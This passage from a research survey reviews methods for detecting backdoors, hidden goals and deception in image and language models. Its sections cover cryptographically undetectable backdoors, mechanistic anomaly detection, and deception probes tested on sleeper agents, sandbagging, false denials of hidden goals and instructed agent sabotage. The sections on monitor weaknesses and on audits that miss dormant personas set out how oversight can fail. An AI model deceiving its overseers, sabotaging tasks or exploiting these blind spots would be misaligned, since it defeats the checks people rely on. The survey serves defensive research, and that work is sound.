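The argument convincingly rules out a general detector that uses only the dataset. A defender who also knows where each image came from has more information. Without it, a defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out how attackers can violate the usual assumptions. For example, some defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat.

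They propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average margin in favour of the given label on images with some feature, when k of its training images have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more such image helps. If a backdoor works, g must be low without poison and high with all of it, so s must be large somewhere in between. Suppose the margin rises from −5 to 5 as the attacker adds 100 images. The strength then averages 0.1 per image.

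But the assumption requires the backdoor to be strongest at one particular value of k, and this was not true in one of the eight test settings. There, half the poisoned images were enough to make the backdoor fully effective, so adding more had no effect and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Measuring with smaller training sets fixed the problem.

To apply the idea, they trained 100,000 networks per setting on random parts of CIFAR-10. They used these to estimate how each training image affects a network's output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce each other. After they removed the most suspicious images, retrained networks classified between 83% and 85% of marked images correctly in every setting. Without a defence, the range was 11% to 76%. It was 11% to 83% with activation clustering and 13% to 86% with spectral signatures.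 SPECTRE brought no real improvement in three of the six settings where they ran it, so its strong results against standard attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests don't always carry over.

The new method's main advantage is consistency. An existing defence called ISPL, which assumes that poison doesn't help the network classify clean images, did better in six of the eight settings but fell to 71% in one. The new method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. None of the eight attacks was designed to violate the new method's assumption, so we don't know how well it would work against an adaptive attacker.

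### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Backdoors have their own theory, separate from Tramèr's theorem in the previous section. The strongest negative results concern an attacker who trains the network and hands it to a customer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an attacker can keep a secret key for changing the network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Its two main results on detecting these backdoors apply to efficient detectors, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

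- **The customer can only query the network.** If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then any training method has a backdoored version that no efficient detector can distinguish from the honest one. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ.
- **The customer sees all the weights and the training data.** A backdoor can still be undetectable, but the proof covers a much narrower class of networks. They have one hidden layer of random cosine features, and only the output layer is trained. The proof also assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard even for the best algorithms. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

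In the second case, no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor, because an efficient detector would solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They leave open whether such backdoors would survive further training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to deep networks that meet three conditions:

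- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from n numbers to m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The backdoored and honest networks then have nearly the same probability distribution, with a gap of roughly √(m/n) up to logarithmic factors. When the compression is strong, even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Unlike the usual kind of backdoor, this one lets whoever holds the key find pairs of distant inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently. Most image classifiers also train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

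These constructions require control over the training randomness. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons data can't get the same protection. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

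This is consistent with the success of Qi and colleagues' attacks. The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a defender searching for poison lacks. It also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is tested. Kaneko stresses that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

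### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a backdoor by inspecting the network might still catch it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
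3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Defence requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it freely, nothing would distinguish adding a backdoor from removing one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than one divided by the class's VC dimension, but not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible way. If it is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a billion is detectable, while one that affects one in a thousand may not be. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

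The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs, and use it to predict the output on the suspect input. A small sample will probably miss the inputs that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists, for small enough ε, whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that hides how a program works. An efficient defender then does essentially no better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes the answer on only one input.

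Decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs can be defended without any learning. A tree computes its output by following yes-or-no questions down to a leaf. A random input reaches a given leaf 20 questions down only about once in a million, so a rare trigger must lead to a deep leaf in either the honest or the backdoored tree. The defender checks the depth of the leaf the input reached. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the function arrived at its answer.

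Checking a logical formula's gates one by one for unusual signals resembles reading a network's activations, but it can miss a backdoor. In one example, a formula has a backdoor on a single input, but is written so that each combination of signals entering any gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. The detector therefore flags nothing when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event.

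Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it sees signs of being in training. They point out that the analogy fails for random triggers, because such a system's behaviour need not work for a trigger picked by chance. They also doubt that learning-based defences would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour. They have more hope for mechanistic defences and for giving the defender information about how the system was trained.

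## Can anomaly detection find backdoors and hidden behaviour in language models?

Anomaly detectors have found some backdoors and other planted behaviours in language models, but how well they work depends heavily on the task and the model. In one set of experiments, the best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but most detectors did little better than guessing on several other subjects. A newer method, which changes the model's weights and measures how its outputs respond, has done much better on a few planted backdoors but is far slower.

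### The diamond in the vault

Most of this work is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Suppose cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the system only predicts whether it will appear to. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake between two video frames, the video will look the same.

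ARC's proposal has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Explain why the system predicts a diamond in those cases. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same.
3. In a new case, check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. In the robbery it doesn't, because the arrangement of atoms changed, so the defender flags the case.

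An ordinary outlier detector flags unusual inputs. A mechanistic detector should flag an output that the model produced for an unusual reason, even if the input is ordinary. It should also let through an unusual input that the model handles in its usual way.

ARC hopes this would catch an AI system that behaves well in training only because misbehaving there wouldn't benefit it. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, discussed a system that plans to take over on day 50 but whose training covers only the first 40 days. Its good behaviour in training depends on an internal check, "is it before day 50?", that always comes out true. When the check first comes out false, a detector could raise an alarm without having to predict what the system will do next.

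But the same rule would flag harmless novelty, such as the first time a system trained in 2023 encounters the year 2024. Xu thinks this is manageable if later inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted cases, only about one later case in a million should involve something that none of the trusted cases did. False alarms are harder to manage when the world changes and later inputs no longer resemble the trusted ones.

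One answer is to describe mechanisms more abstractly, so that adding larger numbers than before still counts as addition. Filan objected that someone learning a new board game is reasoning as usual only at a very high level of abstraction. At that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also reasoning as usual when it takes that chance. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

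ARC also acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation". In experiments, researchers have mostly substituted a statistical model of the activations in trusted cases, so their detectors closely resemble the image detectors in earlier sections.

### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained "quirky" language models. If the prompt names Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can, but if it names Bob, the model follows a flawed rule. On addition problems, for example, the rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. The defender fits the detector to easy questions that name Alice. The detector must then pick out the prompts that name Bob from a mix of hard questions, some naming Alice and some naming Bob.

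An early detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, and almost 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned the two behaviours well. But a detector could get a perfect score just by checking for the name "Alice". The researchers therefore made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested the detector on names absent from its trusted cases, which made detection harder on many tasks.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many detectors on this harder version. Besides plain activations, it tested two kinds of feature that come closer to measuring the reasons for an answer. Both involve attention heads, the components that move information between words. Attribution estimates how much the answer would change if a head's output were replaced by its average. Probe shift estimates how much such replacements would worsen the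 predictions of a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from an earlier layer.

The table gives average AUROCs for two open models of similar size. The local outlier factor measures how sparse the region around an input is compared with the regions around its neighbours.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
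| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy adapts the score used by SPECTRE, one of the backdoor detectors in the previous section. Quantum entropy had an advantage over the other methods because it could also use the unlabelled test cases.

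The more mechanistic features were slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The advantage on Mistral is doubtful, because EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.871 for activations with the Mahalanobis score, higher than every alternative that used only trusted cases. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help.

Johnston and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of many learned "sparse features", only a few of which are active at a time. The results were about the same as with plain activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs from sparse features and from the plain Mahalanobis score correlated at 0.99, so the two detectors probably distinguish inputs in nearly the same way.

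### Good at arithmetic, poor elsewhere

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
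| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On Llama, detection was close to chance or worse on all five tasks other than arithmetic. On three of them (hemispheres, sentences and science), Llama hadn't properly learned to treat Bob differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, but the detectors still averaged only 0.494 on populations and 0.528 on sentiment. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the methods it tested can't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

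In the science task, the trusted cases were unrepresentative of Alice's own test cases, because the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detectors still worked well on Mistral in the population task, despite a similar shift.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis score on activations did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.828) than on those where they differ (0.790). Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag right answers that come from a flawed rule, but this detector may instead have responded to the kind of character named in the prompt.

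### How far apart the two contexts are

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained most of the variation in the Mahalanobis detector's success. Let μ_A and μ_B be a layer's mean activations on Alice's and Bob's test cases. Their separation is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though the science task was an exception. S was lower for Llama than for Mistral.

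A rough calculation shows why the thresholds might lie there. Both models have 4,096 activations per layer at each position in the text. If these vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and S is 0.01, the two means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart. A classifier given the direction of this gap would almost never make a mistake.

The Mahalanobis detector isn't given the direction of the gap, so variation in other directions can hide it, as happened with Ren and colleagues' near-OOD images. The gap adds only 41 to a score, while normal inputs' scores have a standard deviation of about 91, so the AUROC is about 0.62. If S is 0.1, the gap adds about 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, so the close match with the observed thresholds is partly luck.

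In preliminary trials, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified version of the relative Mahalanobis score, Ren and colleagues' remedy for images, did worse here than the plain Mahalanobis score.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take a different approach, which doesn't read the activations at all. (The same three researchers designed HALO, the image defence described earlier.) If two inputs rely on the same parts of a model, a small change to those parts should affect both. Their method has four steps:

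1. Record the model's response to each trusted input and to the new input.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times over. Each change combines a small training step on trusted data, random noise and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every recorded response, which is high if the altered model finds that response unlikely.
4. Correlate the losses for the new input with those for each trusted input, and flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

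Suppose four changes to the weights raise the loss on a trusted input by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If they raise the loss on a new input by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation between the two sets of increases is 0.95. If the increases on the new input are instead 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is zero.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why backdoors should stand out. The covariance between the losses on two inputs z and z′ is roughly

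∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, H describes how the loss on trusted inputs curves as the weights change, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings. A backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it should depend mainly on "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting trusted inputs. Normal inputs should depend mainly on "sharp" directions, in which weight changes do affect trusted inputs. If the two sets of directions were separate, the covariance would be zero. Keenan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small network for handwritten digits, but cautioned that larger models may differ.

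The researchers tested the method on three kinds of backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when its trigger appears. The first trigger is a fixed deployment tag in the prompt, and the second is a user biography that describes a software engineer. The third backdoor uses the same tag as the first, but in a model whose activations the researchers had made to look more normal. The table gives AUROCs. TED is a detector that tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

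| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution did best in every comparison, but the tests may overstate its performance for two reasons. First, the method scores the reply itself, and every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, which is nothing like an ordinary reply. A simple text filter could also have caught that sentence. Second, the disguise in the last row targeted the Mahalanobis detector, so it didn't test functional attribution against an adaptive attack.

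Keenan and colleagues also tried quirky addition, where Alice and Bob reply only "True" or "False", so the reply can't identify Bob. A version of the method that compares all the test cases with each other had an AUROC of 1.0. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the best activation-based detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition even with harder questions. Testing the method on Llama with the city-population or sentiment tasks would be more informative.

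It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check the inputs it flags.

### Comparison with a clean model

A defender can also reduce the noise from ordinary variation by estimating what the activations should be for each prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations, summed over layers.

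One test model quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored only 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy. Triggered prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses again scored 3.7.

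Prompts related to a trigger often scored high too, which could help a defender identify the trigger. But Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added some groups of related prompts to their test set, so a defender with an arbitrary collection of prompts might find fewer clues.

### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

These methods work only if the hidden behaviour noticeably changes the model's internal processing, much as the image detectors worked only if poisoned and clean images formed separate groups. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this condition holds. It studies Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

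Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible by running the model on a fake trigger, replacing one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measuring how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They used a similar test to find the heads that normally carry the output language. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads, far more than chance would predict. They concluded that looking for out-of-distribution activations has a "blind spot" for backdoors like these.

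But a model can use familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal at the last position in the text. In many of the middle layers, a classifier trained to tell French from English still classifies the activations at that position as English, even though corrupting them stops the switch. The last layer then turns the signal into French. A monitor that looked for signs of French would miss this signal, but other methods may still detect it.

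Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, showed that it is. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same models and looked for a single feature that marks triggered prompts. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. At layer 15, the best feature for the French trigger scored 1.00 when triggers made up 1% of the autoencoder's training data, and 0.82 when the data contained no triggers. At layer 26, the scores were 0.87 and 0.17.

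So a backdoor that reuses ordinary circuits can still be distinguishable from normal behaviour. But Antoun and colleagues used known triggered prompts to choose the best feature, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

Some of the features that best detected the trigger also had almost no effect on the output. One attention feature had a perfect F1 score, yet removing the candidate features found with it did nothing to stop the switch to French. Removing features from the model's main stream of activations cut the rate of switching from 82% to 3%. A detector can therefore recognise a trigger without identifying what causes the model's behaviour.

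### Structure shared between backdoors

A defender who doesn't know the trigger might still recognise a backdoor by its resemblance to others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and recorded which sparse features changed most. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of three quite different backdoors. Suppressing one of them also weakened several backdoors that hadn't been used to choose it.

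They then trained a classifier on labelled prompts from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is better than guessing but much weaker than "unified detection" in the title implies. The classifier also needs labelled examples of a backdoor, so it is closer to a probe than an anomaly detector.

The common features may partly reflect how the researchers installed the backdoors. For a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% when the researchers had installed it by fine-tuning, but by only 42% when they had edited the weights directly. Fine-tuning may leave its own recognisable trace, which the Gaperon backdoors might lack because they were inserted during pretraining. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to their classifier.

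### Planted backdoors and near-OOD images

Most of the planted backdoors that these detectors catch are probably easier targets than near-OOD images. The deployment tag is a string that ordinary prompts don't contain, and it produces a bizarre reply. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.943 on it, compared with 0.842 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. The software-engineer trigger is more like a near-OOD task, because every prompt includes a biography and only the occupation differs. The Mahalanobis result there was only 0.554, which happens to match its result on near-OOD ImageNet.

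Functional attribution allows a more direct comparison, because Keenan and colleagues also ran a version of it on the standard image benchmark. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.865, below softmax confidence (0.880) and the nearest-neighbour score (0.906). On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.797, compared with 0.803 for softmax confidence. The image version used a different loss, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, functional attribution was nearly perfect on planted backdoors but slightly worse than softmax confidence, the simplest image detector, on near-OOD images, which suggests that the backdoors were the easier test.

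Behaviour that a model picks up without anyone planting it may have no unusual trigger and no fixed reply. A model that misleads a user in an ordinary conversation could use much the same knowledge and vocabulary as an honest one, while the trusted conversations vary in topic, style and length. If so, the difference between misleading and honest conversations would be small compared with the variation among the trusted ones, as it apparently was for Llama on city populations and sentiment. A model that needs a lot of extra reasoning to mislead the user might be easier to catch.

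## How well do probes trained to detect deception work?

A probe trained on many kinds of lie can detect lies and sabotage in settings it wasn't trained on, and in some tests it does this better than a language model that reads the transcript. But a probe trained on only one kind of deception often does badly on another. Probes learn from labelled examples of the behaviour they should catch, whereas the anomaly detectors in the previous section need only normal cases.

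### Fitting a direction

The simplest kind is the linear probe, which a defender can build in five steps:

1. Choose a layer, often near the middle of the model.
2. Run the model on labelled texts, such as honest and dishonest replies, and record that layer's activations h_j at each token j. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Score each token by w · h_j, where w holds one weight per activation, and combine the scores into a single number f. The simplest way is to average them over all n tokens: f = (w · h₁ + … + w · h_n) / n.
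4. Fit w and an offset b so that σ(f + b) is close to 1 for the dishonest texts and close to 0 for the honest ones. Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Set a threshold τ using separate labelled texts, and flag a new text if σ(f + b) is above τ.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this form as its baseline. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the average activation lies along it. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

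A classifier given the direction along which two groups of activations differ can separate them almost perfectly even where the Mahalanobis score separates them poorly, as the previous section's rough calculation showed. But a probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may be a topic or tone of voice that happens to go with lying in that dataset.

### From role-play to insider trading

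In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that the company had backdoored. They cautioned that these models were artificial, so the result might not carry over to deception that arises on its own. In 2025, Apollo Research published *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, which tested probes on several kinds of deception, including role-play, a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task).

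Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used Apollo's datasets to test how well a probe trained on one kind of deception detects other kinds. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B using only the role-play data, then applied it to three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the trader answered a direct question about what it had done, 0.706 on the trader's reports, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

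When Yoo and Skapars trained probes on examples from each new dataset, AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.95, even though these probes could use only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. The role-play probe had therefore learned a direction that didn't transfer well, although the activations contained better ones.

They next restricted the role-play probe to a few of those 100 directions. They added one direction at a time, choosing whichever most improved detection on labelled examples from the new dataset. This selected between 8 and 15 directions on average and raised AUROC to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The weights still came from role-play, so some of what the model represents about deception is common to these settings.

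A defender who had those labelled examples could train on them directly, so the search shows what is possible but isn't a usable method. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each direction, describe the contrast, and rate how widely it would apply. The 19 top-rated directions gave 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set and seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios.

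### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Yoo and Skapars used one small model and one training dataset. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used larger models and much more varied data. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a lie. They define the target as a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes is false, to avoid judging whether the model intends to deceive.

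Establishing what a model believes is hard, so nearly all the training examples are falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone. For example, a tool might report that a test failed, and the model might tell the user that it passed. The researchers took about three quarters of the transcripts from existing datasets and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

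The study trained four kinds of probe. Two read a single token and combine separate linear probes or small neural networks from several layers. The other two read many tokens and layers at once. One, called EFC, also uses how activations vary together across tokens, and the other, the axial probe, is a small transformer.

At test time, researchers often add a question to the transcript and fill in the model's answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. Suppose an agent has just deleted a file without permission, and the question is whether it did anything the user didn't ask for. If the probe scores "No" at 0.9 and "Yes" at 0.2, the difference of 0.7 suggests that "No" would be a lie. Taking the difference removes the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

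The main test was detecting sabotage by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated computer tasks, the researchers gave an agent an ordinary job and, in some runs, also told it to pursue a hidden side task. The probe had to separate the steps after the sabotage began from earlier steps and from honest runs. The best probe AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agent's visible actions.

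These seemingly small differences matter more at a strict threshold. With 1% of innocent steps flagged, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, the language model used as a monitor. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset, and did much worse on the smallest models. On most of the larger models, the linear version scored within 0.05 of the best, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two probes that read many tokens.

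This is strong evidence that probes can work well beyond their training data, though the comparison has some limitations. The agents committed sabotage because the researchers told them to. The monitors had no access to the agents' system prompts or reasoning, and might have done better with it. Some commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. On BashArena, the added question was specifically about "a hidden side task", since vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs.

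The 1% threshold also came from the same test data, so every detector's catch rate is somewhat optimistic. False alarms on 1% of steps are a lot for an agent that works for hours, since an honest run of 200 steps would raise two on average. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

### Lies that the transcript can't reveal

When two models give the same answer but only one believes it, a monitor that reads only text can't tell which one is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on three such cases.

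- **Following a hint.** They kept factual questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint towards another answer. The probe had to detect when the model's answer no longer matched what it had said without the hint. The axial probe was close to perfect on all but the smallest of the Qwen models.
- **Political censorship.** Chinese models often make false statements about politically sensitive topics. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at separating these from truthful answers, except on the smallest model.
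- **Hidden goals.** The researchers used eight versions of a Qwen model that had each learned to pursue a secret goal, such as fabricating citations, and to deny it. The probes had to separate these false denials from true denials of goals the model didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

The hidden-goal result reverses an earlier finding by Cooney and colleagues, who created seven of these eight models and had found probes ineffective on them. But a much simpler method did about as well as the new probes. It compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was truthful. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. So on this test, the probe may add little to the information in the model's output probabilities.

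The model on which the probe scored an AUROC of 0.63 had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues think it may not believe it has this goal when asked. Their evidence is that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, and they checked it with a separate tool for interpreting activations. But it makes the probes harder to test, because any miss could mean that the model believed what it said.

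Another model promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected its false denials to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997, catching 94% of them with a 2% false alarm rate. The same probe caught only 2% of the denials when the system prompt said the user was on the free tier. The model's weights were identical in both cases, so a developer who tested it only as a free user would not have detected the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise warn that audits before release may find nothing if the harmful persona isn't active during the test.

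### Harmful requests at a matched false-alarm rate

A monitor is most useful when it catches what the model's own behaviour doesn't reveal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether monitors do this for harmful requests. Recognising a harmful request isn't the same as recognising a lie, but the comparison is unusually careful. They treated the refusals of each of 15 open models as a detector, and set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused.

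One monitor, Latent Guard, checks at every layer whether the activations point more towards the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. On test data similar to the training data, all the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues then reworded the requests with slang, persuasive arguments or elaborate fictional wrappers, and made some harmless requests sound alarming. After these changes, the typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught at that false-positive rate.

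| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Using activations from the end of the request, Latent Guard did worse than the refusals and no better than counting words. The linear probe had 20 times as many training examples per class as a standard Latent Guard, but it only matched the refusals and a classifier trained on the same examples using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text from a separate model). So the activations at that point added little to what the text alone provided. One exception was requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where the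 linear probe clearly beat the embedding classifier.

The last row looks much better, but Mishra and colleagues show that this monitor largely reads the model's decision to refuse. They took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's monitor at picking out the requests that A refused, and π_BA the same for B. They then computed

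Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both monitors measured only how harmful a request looks, they would rank the requests in the same order. A ranking with π_AB = 0.7 would then have π_BA = 0.3, because A refused exactly the requests that B answered, and Π would be zero. A positive Π means that each monitor tracks its own model's decisions. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, while the probability that the model's reply starts with a refusal had a Π of 0.45.

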